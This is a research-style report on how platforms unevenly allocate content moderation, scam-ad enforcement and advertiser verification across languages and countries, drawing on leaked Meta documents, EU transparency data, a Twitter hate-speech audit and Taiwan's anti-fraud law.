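# AI Misuse Where Platforms Invest Least in Trust and Safety

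## How platforms decide which countries and languages to protect

Trust and safety is internet companies' term for the staff, software and rules they use to stop people from using their services to harm others. Much of the work is content moderation, which means finding and acting on posts or adverts that break a platform's rules or the law. Large platforms moderate content in every country where they operate, but much better in some than in others. A fake investment advert in English aimed at Londoners has to get past software trained on English and reviewers who can read it, and it may attract a regulator's attention. The same advert in Quechua, an indigenous language of the Andes, may face almost none of these checks.

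Generative AI has made differences in protection matter more. Anyone with a laptop can now produce synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. These include deepfakes, which show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Scammers use deepfakes to sell fake investments, harassers use them to make sexual images of women they know, and political operatives use them to attribute false statements to opponents. This misuse may do the most damage where protection is weakest, but that needs checking.

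Much of what outsiders know about how platforms allocate protection is about Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, because many of its internal documents have leaked.

### One post and one advert

Suppose someone uploads a doctored picture of a woman to Facebook with an abusive caption in Swahili. Software screens the post before anyone complains. In the process Meta (2022) describes, a machine learning model called a classifier predicts whether the post breaks a particular rule, such as the ban on hate speech. A separate system then uses the prediction to delete the post, show it to fewer people, or send it to a human reviewer. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), near-certain violations may be removed automatically, and less certain ones go to staff.

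Language matters even when the post is a picture, because companies rely heavily on text such as captions, transcripts and subtitles to judge images and video. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) makes this point and cites research which found that Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxicity in text, underrates toxicity in Swahili and Hindi and does better on similar material in English and German. If the software can't interpret a caption, the post probably stays up until somebody objects.

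The woman reports the picture and picks a category from a menu, which determines where the report goes. Software may resolve the report without human review. Otherwise the post joins a queue, which Meta ranks by severity (how much harm could follow), virality (how quickly people are sharing the post) and the likelihood that the post breaks a rule. This is a sensible way to use reviewers' limited time, but it probably works against small languages. A post that circulates among a few thousand speakers will rarely spread as fast as an English one, and the likelihood score comes from software that may not handle the language. Once someone has reviewed the post, Meta notifies the woman. If she disagrees, she can request another review, and that decision is final. The person who posted the picture can also appeal.

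*The tier list*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, quotes an internal Facebook note from May 2019 announcing that the company would automatically close some reports without resolving them if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. The stated reasons were that reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate speech reports and that the review budget was overrunning. By 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. That estimate was reported in a 2025 series of articles on leaked documents, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

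Platforms treat adverts differently, checking them before anyone sees them. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, its review is mostly automated and usually finishes within 24 hours. It can cover the images, the text, the target audience and the web page behind the link. Meta may review an advert again while it runs, and users can report it. An advertiser whose advert is rejected can edit it or ask for another review.

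In November 2025, Horwitz tested Meta's defences with adverts promising a return of 10% a week, or more than 14,000% a year compounded. He bought them through agencies that resell access to Meta's advertising accounts, and told the agencies that he meant to break the rules. The adverts started going live within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. He could not run them in Taiwan or Singapore, because both require advertisers to pass an identity check, known as advertiser verification, before their adverts run. The test used a weak spot, because the accounts came from big Chinese agencies whose adverts Meta takes down only after human review. When Horwitz tried an ordinary account, Meta's system shut down a flagged advert at once.

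Meta also judges advertisers as well as their adverts. Its software estimates the odds that an advertiser is committing fraud, and according to documents that Reuters obtained, the company bans an advertiser only if that estimate is at least 95%. Meta charges likely scammers below that threshold more to win auctions for advertising space. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that scam reports fell in testing. But the threshold probably protects users unevenly across languages, because software with few examples of scams in Tamil, for instance, will seldom give a Tamil scammer a 95% estimate.

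### Moderators, laws and police

The woman in the Swahili example could get help from reviewers and classifiers that can handle her language, a law that penalizes the platform for failing her, or police who can reach the man who posted the picture. Any of these can be weak. A *low-coverage market* is a country or language community with few moderators for its volume of content, weak legal enforcement, or both. These conditions don't always occur together, so it helps to specify which is meant.

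A platform can give a country top priority and still lack basic moderation software for some of its biggest languages, as Facebook did in India. At the end of 2019, according to Platformer, Facebook staff sorted the world's countries into tiers for election protection. They put India in the top tier with Brazil and the United States, and gave it "war rooms" and continuous monitoring. They put most of the world in the bottom tier, where staff would look at election material only if a moderator escalated it. Yet an undated internal study of Hindu nationalist networks in India found that much of their inflammatory content was never flagged, because the company lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali.

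Singapore has strict anti-scam laws, English as an official language, and police who clearly pay attention to scams. Even so, the police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram, according to Reuters. When the police later sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. In the staff's words, the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", a problem that more Singaporean moderators would not have fixed.

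Policing differs from the other two because it depends on where the offender lives. Someone with excellent moderation in their own language and a competent local police force may still have nobody able to arrest a thief on another continent. In one case from the same reporting, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to push a cryptocurrency scam on her friends. At least five of them lost money. An Edmonton investigator helped trace C$65,000 of the money to bank accounts in Nigeria that he said Canadian police "can't touch". China raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Meta believed that about a quarter of all the adverts for scams and banned products on its platforms came from China, and consultants it hired concluded that the Chinese authorities generally leave advertisers alone if they only cheat foreigners.

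### What pulls the spending

Advertising revenue, one possible factor in these decisions, varies widely by region. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that in the third quarter of 2025 the image-sharing site Pinterest earned $7.64 per user in the United States and Canada, $1.31 in Europe and $0.21 in the rest of the world. The highest figure is about 36 times the lowest. Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, of which under $22 billion, or about 11%, came from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East combined. However, Meta assigns revenue by the advertiser's address, so a Chinese shop's adverts to Brazilians count as Asian revenue. The regional figures therefore understate how much Brazilian users are worth to the company.

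Protecting a language also costs roughly the same however many people speak it. Facebook staff estimated that building hate speech classifiers and improving enforcement typically took a year once a country became a priority. That work costs very little per user when it covers 300 million people who bring in a lot of revenue, but it looks like a bad investment for five million poor users. A former Meta employee interviewed by Shahid and colleagues said that the trust and safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. That is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with these costs. In *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), who both work in trust and safety, write that most platforms instead invest where they have the most users. India would fare far better under that rule than under one based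 on revenue. Mukherjee and Mathew would prefer to rank communities by how vulnerable they are and how badly the current tools serve them.

Governments can influence which countries platforms protect. Reuters found that in October 2024 Meta executives brought Mark Zuckerberg a plan to concentrate scam enforcement on countries where they feared regulation soon, instead of cracking down rapidly. Fines alone were not much of a threat, because the company expected penalties of up to $1 billion and was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. It did fear having to verify every advertiser. Taiwan's law on verification is covered in its own section. Stone denied that Meta acts only when forced.

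Press attention works in a similar way, as an episode in Japan shows. Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching the Ad Library, its public database of adverts, to see how bad the scams were. Staff then worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for most, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scams that came up. The stated aim was to make bad adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this was not misleading, since an advert that leaves the library also leaves the platform. He has a point, because Japanese users did see fewer scams, though this was because officials were looking. Meta later built keyword lists for other countries, but a country where no official or reporter searches the library gets little protection from this method.

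The last factor is training data. Swahili and Tamil each have tens of millions of speakers, yet both are low-resource languages, meaning that little digital text or speech exists for training AI systems. By Mukherjee and Mathew's count, ten languages make up 82% of internet content. Tools designed for English also waste some of the data that does exist. Shahid and colleagues, who interviewed 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, describe software that trims words to their roots before analysing them. It turns a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into a root that means "sprout", so the harassment goes undetected. Companies are also partly responsible for the shortage. Interviewees in the industry said they could get user posts easily, while academics had lost most of their access.

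### The 2021 figure, and what came after

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave US regulators and Congress internal documents that became known as the Facebook Papers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that, according to a 2020 summary in the documents, 84% of the company's effort against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world. The Wall Street Journal also reviewed the documents and, according to Business Insider's summary, found that employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours on false and misleading content in 2020, about 87% of them (2.8 million) on content posted in the United States.

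The two measures agree well enough to trust the general size of the gap. But the figure is six years old, comes from a US presidential election year, and covers only misinformation, so it doesn't show how Meta divided its work on scam adverts or sexual images. Shahid and colleagues still cite 87% in the present tense, as a share of the budget, but it is safer to treat it as a historical figure.

Meta later reported that it had over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages, but that total doesn't show how many work in each language. Some platforms have since had to publish moderator counts for each language, which the next section examines. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced a gradual move to newer AI systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

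If those systems work, the year-long wait for a classifier will no longer be much of an excuse. Meta's early results are good. One system caught 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had spotted, and another caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta did not break these results down by language, so they don't show how well the systems work in less-protected languages. Mukherjee and Mathew doubt that large language models will close the gap between languages on their own, because the models learn mostly from English and a few other dominant languages.

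Independent researchers are badly placed to find out how platforms decide which countries and languages to protect. In *Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World*, Mukherjee, Elswah and Abidin (2026) describe editing a journal issue on trust and safety outside the West. They received 11 submissions on content moderation and published none, mainly because the researchers who submitted them could not get enough data from the platforms.

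### What the new tools do

These tools require no editing skill. Voice-cloning software uses a short recording of a person to speak a typed sentence in that person's voice. Face swapping puts the face from a photograph onto somebody else's body in a video. A nudify app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image.

The savings from AI are largest for anyone moving into a new language. A scammer who wanted a Portuguese advert used to need a fluent writer, a presenter and someone to edit the video. Now a chatbot translates the script and a cloned voice reads it. Horwitz's test at Reuters gives a sense of how ordinary AI-made adverts have become. Meta's own advertising software offered him ten AI-made variants of his scam, with new text and invented people of different ethnicities. He declined its proposal to run them all and put his money behind whichever did best.

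Speech software learns from recordings, so cloned voices tend to sound worse in low-resource languages. The same data shortage that weakens classifiers therefore gives some protection against voice fakes. It gives none against nudify apps, because the images they produce don't depend on language. Platforms still need reviewers who understand the threats or insults that come with those images.

The cases below bear on three questions. Do scams, sexual images and political fakes made with AI do more harm where moderators, laws or police are scarcest, or do they appear wherever there are money and targets? Can detection tools, which estimate whether AI made or altered a recording or image, work on the languages and poor-quality files common in those places? What should the law require of the companies that build AI models, when someone else usually runs the app and a third party runs the platform?

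## Moderators per language, and an audit of what they removed

Since 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to disclose how many people they employ to moderate content and which languages those people speak. Before that, outsiders had to rely on leaks. According to the Daily Dot, a news site, the report that X (formerly Twitter) filed in October 2023 listed 2,294 moderators, over 90% of whom worked mainly in English. Another 81 worked in German, 52 in French, 20 in Spanish and two in Italian.

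A count like this means little without the amount of content in each language. Two Italian-speaking moderators might be plenty on a site where hardly anyone writes in Italian. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), by Manuel Tonneau of the University of Oxford and his colleagues, compares the two for X and YouTube.

### Moderators per post

The researchers averaged the moderator counts from reports that six companies published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. If a report left out an official EU language, they recorded zero moderators for it. For the volume of content, they used all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022 for X, and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. Software identified the language of each item, and the researchers adjusted its output to match the judgments of native speakers. They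 then divided the number of moderators for each language by the volume of content in that language, and compared each ratio with the one for English.

*Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, an article in the trade publication The Media Leader, includes several of the results. X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. Portuguese had 9% of that level, and Arabic and Spanish had 7% each, or roughly two moderators per million posts. On YouTube, the same three languages averaged 55% of the English level. YouTube had more moderators per video for most European languages than for English. Spanish and Portuguese were exceptions, which may mean that YouTube underinvests in Latin America. Since the two companies staff the same languages so differently, the difficulty of moderating Spanish or Arabic can't be the main explanation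 for the gaps.

Some of the worst gaps were inside the EU. About 16 million EU users of X, 14% of the total, lived in countries where it had no moderator for the national language. LinkedIn had 8 million such users and Snapchat 7 million, while YouTube, Meta and TikTok covered nearly every official language. X offered menus in Greek, Czech and Romanian but reported no moderators for those languages. Judged by moderators alone, a low-coverage market can be a fairly rich country with an active regulator.

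The ratios are rough. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* reports that X said its listed moderators were "not specifically designated to only work on EU matters", so its counts are probably a reasonable match for worldwide tweets. Other companies' counts may not match worldwide posts as well. DFRLab, a disinformation research group, reported in *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) that Meta and TikTok said staff outside the EU also handle English, Spanish and Portuguese. If YouTube's figures omit Spanish speakers working in Latin America, 55% is too low. Very small numbers distort the ratios too. X had about as many moderators for Bulgarian as for Italian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. Nobody knows whether 27 moderators per million posts is enough for English.

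The biggest limitation is that most platforms published counts only for EU languages. X also listed Arabic, which is why it appears in the comparison, but gave no figure for Turkish or Indonesian in 2023. No comparable counts exist for most African and Asian languages, including many with far more speakers than Bulgarian. The data include English only as a single total, which can't show whether a post from Lagos gets the same attention as one from London. The preprint therefore gives good evidence of unequal staffing among a few large languages, but no evidence about Hausa or Bengali.

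More recent reports haven't filled the gap. A standard template that the EU introduced in July 2025 requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight platforms' first reports under the template. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

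### What Twitter removed

Moderator counts measure capacity, but a company can have many moderators who remove very little. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measured removal directly, using the same one-day collection of tweets. It sampled tweets in eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and from four countries where most tweets were in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Each of the 12 groups had 30,000 tweets picked at random and another 15,000 picked with a preference for those that quickly drew likes and replies, for a total of 540,000.

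Three native speakers read every tweet and decided whether it was hateful under Twitter's policy at the time, meaning that it attacked people for characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Insults that didn't target such a characteristic counted as offensive, not hateful. The readers also marked scams and adult content in part of the sample. In February 2023, five months after the tweets were posted, the researchers checked which were still online.

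About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or roughly one every two days for someone reading 200 tweets a day. After five months, 144 of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples (20.4%) had disappeared. That figure overstates Twitter's enforcement, because the data don't distinguish tweets the company deleted from tweets users deleted themselves. 8.6% of the hateful tweets disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the people who posted hate in the sample and 8.2% of everyone else, so posting hate made almost no difference to the chance of suspension. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than the rest, with 12 of 60 gone.

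Of 147 scam tweets, 83 (56%) had disappeared, as had half of the adult content. After adjusting for other features of the tweet and its author, the researchers estimated that being a scam raised the chance of removal by 29 percentage points and being adult content raised it by 17, while the estimate for hate was close to zero. Of the 83 missing scam tweets, 78 came from suspended accounts. That suggests Twitter was catching scammers by how their accounts behaved as well as by what they wrote, although signs of automated posting explained only about a quarter of the difference.

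In the audit's American sample, 27 of 30 scam tweets (90%) were gone, compared with 15 of 66 for India, 19 of 63 for Kenya and 12 of 33 for Nigeria, or 28% across the three. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gap. The readers often disagreed about what was a scam, especially in Nigeria. The researchers inferred users' countries from their profiles, which worked for only about a quarter of them, and one spam network could account for many of the 30 American tweets. Still, the comparison points to weaker enforcement against scams in the three poorer countries.

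### Bad judges, useful sorters

The researchers needed two measures to test whether software could have removed the hate without moderators. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that break the rule. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking items that the software flags. A system that flags everything has perfect recall but very low precision, while one that flags only the most blatant tweet has high precision but very low recall.

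When harmful posts are rare, it is very hard to catch most of them without also flagging many innocent ones. Suppose 10,000 tweets include 29 hateful ones, the rate in the audit, and a classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would find 23 hateful tweets and flag about 199 innocent ones, a precision of around 10%. A platform that deleted everything flagged would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

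A high overall accuracy can hide this. According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15% for its automated moderation of users' posts in the second half of 2025. Taken literally, the system was nearly always right because nearly everything on YouTube is harmless, and it missed almost every violation. The recall is so low that it may reflect an odd way of counting. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, while X claimed nearly 99% for both. Recall is harder to trust, since a company can calculate it only if it knows what it missed. Tonneau and colleagues could measure recall because people had read a random sample.

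They tested popular free classifiers, Google's Perspective tool, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model released after the tweets were posted. None had both high precision and high recall in any language. The most common mistake was treating crude language as hate. Of the tweets that the classifiers scored as most hateful, 38% were offensive without attacking a protected group. The classifiers also flagged people who quoted hate to complain about it. Performance was worst in Turkish, Arabic and Indonesian, and was better in French, Spanish and Portuguese than in English.

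OpenAI has since released stronger models, so GPT-5.1's failure doesn't settle what current software can do. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports a more recent test of five open systems, two of them current models built to filter harmful text, on hateful sentences and harmless lookalikes in 11 languages. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi typed in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened. Two of the three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, and the test included no commercial moderation service. Large platforms may have something better, but the results are evidence against assuming that improvements in English will carry over to other languages.

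Classifiers did much better at ranking tweets for a moderator to review. When Tonneau and colleagues sorted tweets by score, about half of the hateful ones landed in the top 3.2%. In the example above, a moderator who read the 320 highest-scoring tweets out of 10,000 would find 14 or 15 of the 29 hateful ones in about three hours. The software sets the reading order and a person judges each tweet, so low precision wastes some of the moderator's time but doesn't delete innocent posts.

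### What the staff could have prevented

How much could Twitter's moderators have achieved this way? The researchers simulated it. The number of tweets that a team can review in a day is

*moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet.*

The study assumed that moderators review 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three of them review each tweet, so each moderator effectively handles about 267 tweets a day. It took X's reported staffing for late 2023 and assumed that 31% of it dealt with hate, since hate accounted for that share of manual decisions in 2024. Moderators read tweets in order of a score that combined how hateful the software rated a tweet with how many reactions it had drawn in its first ten minutes. The study measured the share of all reactions to hateful tweets that prompt removal would have prevented, using reactions as a stand-in for the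 number of people who would have seen the tweets.

Under the formula, about six of the 20 Spanish moderators that X listed in October 2023 would be working on hate, and they could review some 1,650 tweets a day. The audit's figures imply about 12 million original tweets in Spanish on the day it sampled, roughly 39,000 of them hateful. Even if a perfect ranking put the hateful tweets first, the moderators could not review most of them.

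On average, the simulated staff prevented 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with published counts. Protection was meaningful in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Arabic was hard to protect both because it has many tweets and because the software ranks them poorly. Reaching a high level of protection took about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

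Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would have taken about 21,700 moderators and 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. English alone would have cost 1.3%. The maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10% of worldwide turnover. The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend money, not because of technical limits. I find that convincing for English and German, but less so for Arabic and Turkish. Those two languages push up the total cost and, as the researchers point out, fall outside British and EU jurisdiction, so regulators who can impose such fines have little reason to care about them. The estimate also leaves out managers, training and offices, although it generously assumes that three people read every tweet.

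The simulation seems to conflict with what Twitter did. It predicts good protection in some languages and almost none in others, but Twitter's actual removal rates were low in all of them. The table below compares the two, with staffing ratios from the preprint and everything else from the audit.

| Language | Share of original tweets | X's moderators per post, relative to English | Exposure to hate that staff could prevent (simulated) | Hateful tweets gone after five months |
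|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.6% | 100% | Meaningful | 15 of 58 (26%) |
| German | 0.7% | Above 100% | Meaningful | 12 of 74 (16%) |
| French | 1.6% | Below 100% | Meaningful | 36 of 181 (20%) |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 7% | Near zero | 17 of 97 (18%) |
| Arabic | 6.6% | 7% | Near zero | 17 of 76 (22%) |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 9% | Near zero | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| Turkish | 2.2% | No count | Not simulated | 35 of 151 (23%) |
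| Indonesian | 2.9% | No count | Not simulated | 9 of 37 (24%) |

Arabic had a small fraction of the moderators that English had, but about the same share of hateful tweets disappeared in both languages. The most likely explanation is that the simulation describes what a team could do if it focused on the worst and most visible hate, and Twitter's team wasn't doing that in any language. The hateful tweets with the most reactions were, if anything, slightly less likely to disappear. Extra moderators who read English don't protect English speakers from a kind of harm the company isn't acting on.

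The samples are also small. With 32 to 181 hateful tweets per language, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 18 to 26 percentage points, and could easily have missed a real gap of 10 points. Their failure to find a difference in removal by language therefore doesn't show that there was none. Account suspensions did vary by language overall, but no single language stood out after correction for the number of comparisons.

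Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in force at the time, allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal content. Even so, hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in languages not covered by such a law. The researchers suggest that this was because the fines punished failures of reporting and procedure, while the duty to remove content went unenforced.

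### From hate speech to AI misuse

The audit contains no deepfakes. The tweets date from September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the readers judged only text. They looked at ordinary posts, while many of the scams in later sections are adverts, which platforms check before publication. The audit therefore can't show how often platforms miss a cloned voice or how quickly they remove sexual deepfakes.

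The study also spans Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, after which he cut its staff and relaxed its rules. The posts were checked five months after they went up, and the sale fell in between, so the low removal rate could in principle reflect moderation under either owner. Tonneau and colleagues mostly blame the old management, since its moderators stayed for about a month and left even blatant calls for violence online. The results also didn't change when they excluded accounts that Musk had reinstated. Either way, the removal figures describe 2022 and may be a poor guide to X now.

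Some of these findings should carry over to AI misuse. Deepfake scams and sexual fakes are a small share of all posts, so software that detects them will have the same problem with precision, and sorting posts for human review should help there too. How seriously Twitter took a category of harm made a bigger visible difference to removal than language did, so a country's protection against hate may be a poor guide to its protection against fraud. Twitter's method of suspending accounts may work on scammers even where moderators can't read the posts, though the figures from India, Kenya and Nigeria suggest that it worked less well there.

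### Moderators who can't read the post

Counting moderators by language also assumes that an Arabic moderator can read Arabic posts. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) found in *Content Moderation in the Global South* that this is often untrue. Their 18-month study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, covered the same four languages as Shahid and colleagues: Swahili, Tamil, Quechua and Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia). They surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, company staff and activists.

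Companies often hire moderators from one country and give them posts from the whole region. A Moroccan moderator may have to judge slang from another country, and the researchers link many mistakes to this. Some moderators also get English posts from all over the world because they understand basic English. Four outsourcing firms, Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix, do most of the work in these languages. Their moderators described long hours, low pay and little psychological support.

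Users complained about both missed abuse and wrongful deletion. Tamil and Quechua speakers in particular thought companies were trying to silence them. Some Quechua speakers, however, chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had found that nobody moderated it. Anyone spreading abuse could exploit the same gap. The survey can't show how common any of this is, because it covered heavy social media users and relied on what they reported. But the evidence from moderators fits the thin staffing in the EU reports.

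JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead gives moderators content in their native language, and its users were much happier with the results. The researchers weren't sure this would work on a much larger site.

Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker, moderated videos for TikTok at its hub in Kenya. Drawing on an interview in the Christian Science Monitor, Chamisa (2026) reports in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* that Tsegay's queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. Tsegay usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had reported it. That rule would miss a scam voiced over harmless pictures until many people had complained, and it would let an organised group remove an innocent video by reporting it together.

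TikTok told the Monitor that it combines technology with human moderators across many languages, but wouldn't say which African languages its software covers. Chamisa argues that over 98% of Africa's languages are invisible to moderation systems. That goes further than the evidence, a 2025 review of general language models. The review found that only 42 African languages appeared in the models to any real extent, and that the models handled just four with any consistency: Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy. TikTok's tools may cover more or fewer. Chamisa sells moderation software for African languages, and so has a commercial interest in the gap in coverage.

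Platforms can remove a lot of content even in countries whose languages they cover thinly. TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first three months of 2025 and 592,000 in the next three, and said automated systems did most of this. In February 2025, a Kenyan who posts about politics in Swahili found his account gone. TikTok restored it after an appeal but never told him why it had acted.

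### Volunteers

X also relies on its users to correct misleading posts through its Community Notes programme. Volunteers write short notes about posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In principle, the programme could reach languages that no company would pay to moderate.

In *Community Notes*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) counted 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025, after the programme had opened worldwide. Of these, 413,950 were in English and 2,269 were in Arabic. About 7% of the Arabic notes were rated helpful, so Arabic speakers saw roughly 165 notes in ten months. Hindi had 391 notes, Urdu 111 and Tamil 96. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none rated helpful.

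Stewart and colleagues didn't know how many posts people wrote in each language, so they couldn't say how much of this reflects activity on X. As a rough comparison, Arabic made up 6.6% of original tweets in the audit's one-day snapshot from 2022 and 0.3% of the later notes. Spanish and Portuguese together made up about 12% of tweets and 16% of notes, well above their share of moderators. Volunteers therefore don't simply repeat the companies' priorities. But they need time, reliable sources to link to and enough other people to rate their work, and smaller communities may lack all of these. Bilingual users may also prefer to write notes in English, and India joined the programme only in April 2024.

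Notes also work better when professionals have done some of the checking. Raters found 12.7% of the notes that cited a certified fact-checking organisation helpful, compared with 8.1% of those that didn't. But 24 languages each have only one certified organisation that publishes mainly in them, and Urdu has none. About three-quarters of certified organisations receive money from Meta. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers with a similar notes system in the United States, and it may extend the change to other countries.

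## Taiwan's advertiser verification law and where the scam ads went

Platforms can verify an advertiser's identity without anyone reading the advert. They ask who is paying, check the answer against something like a digital signature or a bank account, and reject people who fail. In principle, this protects Hausa speakers as well as English speakers, which makes it attractive for places with few moderators. Taiwan requires the biggest platforms to verify every advertiser, and the effects there are unusually well documented because Meta studied them and Reuters obtained the studies.

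### From financial adverts to all adverts

Fake investment adverts rose sharply in Taiwan in 2023, and many used the names of famous people. The Taipei Times (2023) mentions Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and Sophie Chang, whose husband founded Taiwan's biggest chipmaker. That year Taiwan passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. According to the Reuters stories collected by the Pulitzer Prizes, regulators also told Meta privately that they expected it to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it. Months later the regulators were still dissatisfied, and in 2024 they told Meta and the other large platforms to verify all advertisers.

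The new rules are part of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which Taiwan passed in July 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) applied it to Facebook, Instagram, Google, YouTube, TikTok and the messaging app Line. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, sets out the duties. Since 1 January 2025 platforms have had to verify and disclose the identities of both the advertiser and whoever funds the advert. An advert that uses an AI-generated likeness of a person must carry a label. When the police or the ministry report a suspected scam, the platform has 24 hours to take it down, and if it doesn't, it may have to compensate victims alongside the scammer. Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $345,000), and the ministry can impose them for each advert. In serious cases the government can restrict traffic to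 a site or block it.

Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, making it cheaper to leave the country than to disobey.

Meta estimated that 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth about $342 million a year, broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. That implies total advertising revenue there of around $1.9 billion a year. At $180,000 each, fines for 11,000 unverified scam adverts would have exceeded that revenue. In June 2025, according to the Taipei Times, the ministry said it had found about 120,000 scam adverts, though that total also covered Google, Line and TikTok. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

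The fines that followed were much smaller than those threatened. In May 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) reported, the ministry fined Meta NT$500,000 (about $17,000) for each of two adverts whose backers Facebook had failed to disclose. In July, the Taipei Times reported a second fine, of NT$15 million for 23 more cases. In August, according to the Taipei Times, Meta was fined NT$2.5 million for leaving 77 false adverts up for more than 24 hours after the Taipei city government reported them. The three fines add up to NT$18.5 million, close to the $590,000 that the ministry gave Reuters as its total for 2025. At the threatened rate, that would have covered three adverts. Meta feared how large the fines could become, and perhaps a block, since the fines it paid gave it no reason to change anything.

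### A fall of 29% and a fall of 96%

In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam adverts by 96% and impersonation scam adverts by 94% over the past year. These figures measure different things, so they can all be right.

The ministry's figures probably come from its own monitoring. In June 2025 it said that its fraud-scanning AI software was finding fewer than 1,000 fake celebrity adverts a week, down from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024. The earlier figure dates from two months before the act passed and more than seven months before the identity checks became compulsory. In the meantime the ministry launched an app for reporting scams, which received more than 22,000 reports, and asked platforms to take down the adverts it found. The police had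 more than 63,000 adverts removed in the first five months of 2025. The 96% fall therefore reflects everything Taiwan did, and it covers the type of advert Taiwan was trying hardest to remove.

The ministry's count may also miss some scams because it relies on keyword searches, which scammers can evade by changing their wording. Huang Ya-ping, a senior official at the agency that enforces the act, said that fraudulent tactics kept evolving and that the software would need continued training.

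Meta's figure covers scam adverts in general and is meant to isolate the effect of verification, so it is the better guide to what an identity check does by itself. However, "up to" means that it was the best result, and Reuters doesn't report the others. The figure also covers only the immediate effect, which could shrink if scammers learn to pass the check, or grow if a platform uses the identities it has collected to keep banned advertisers from returning.

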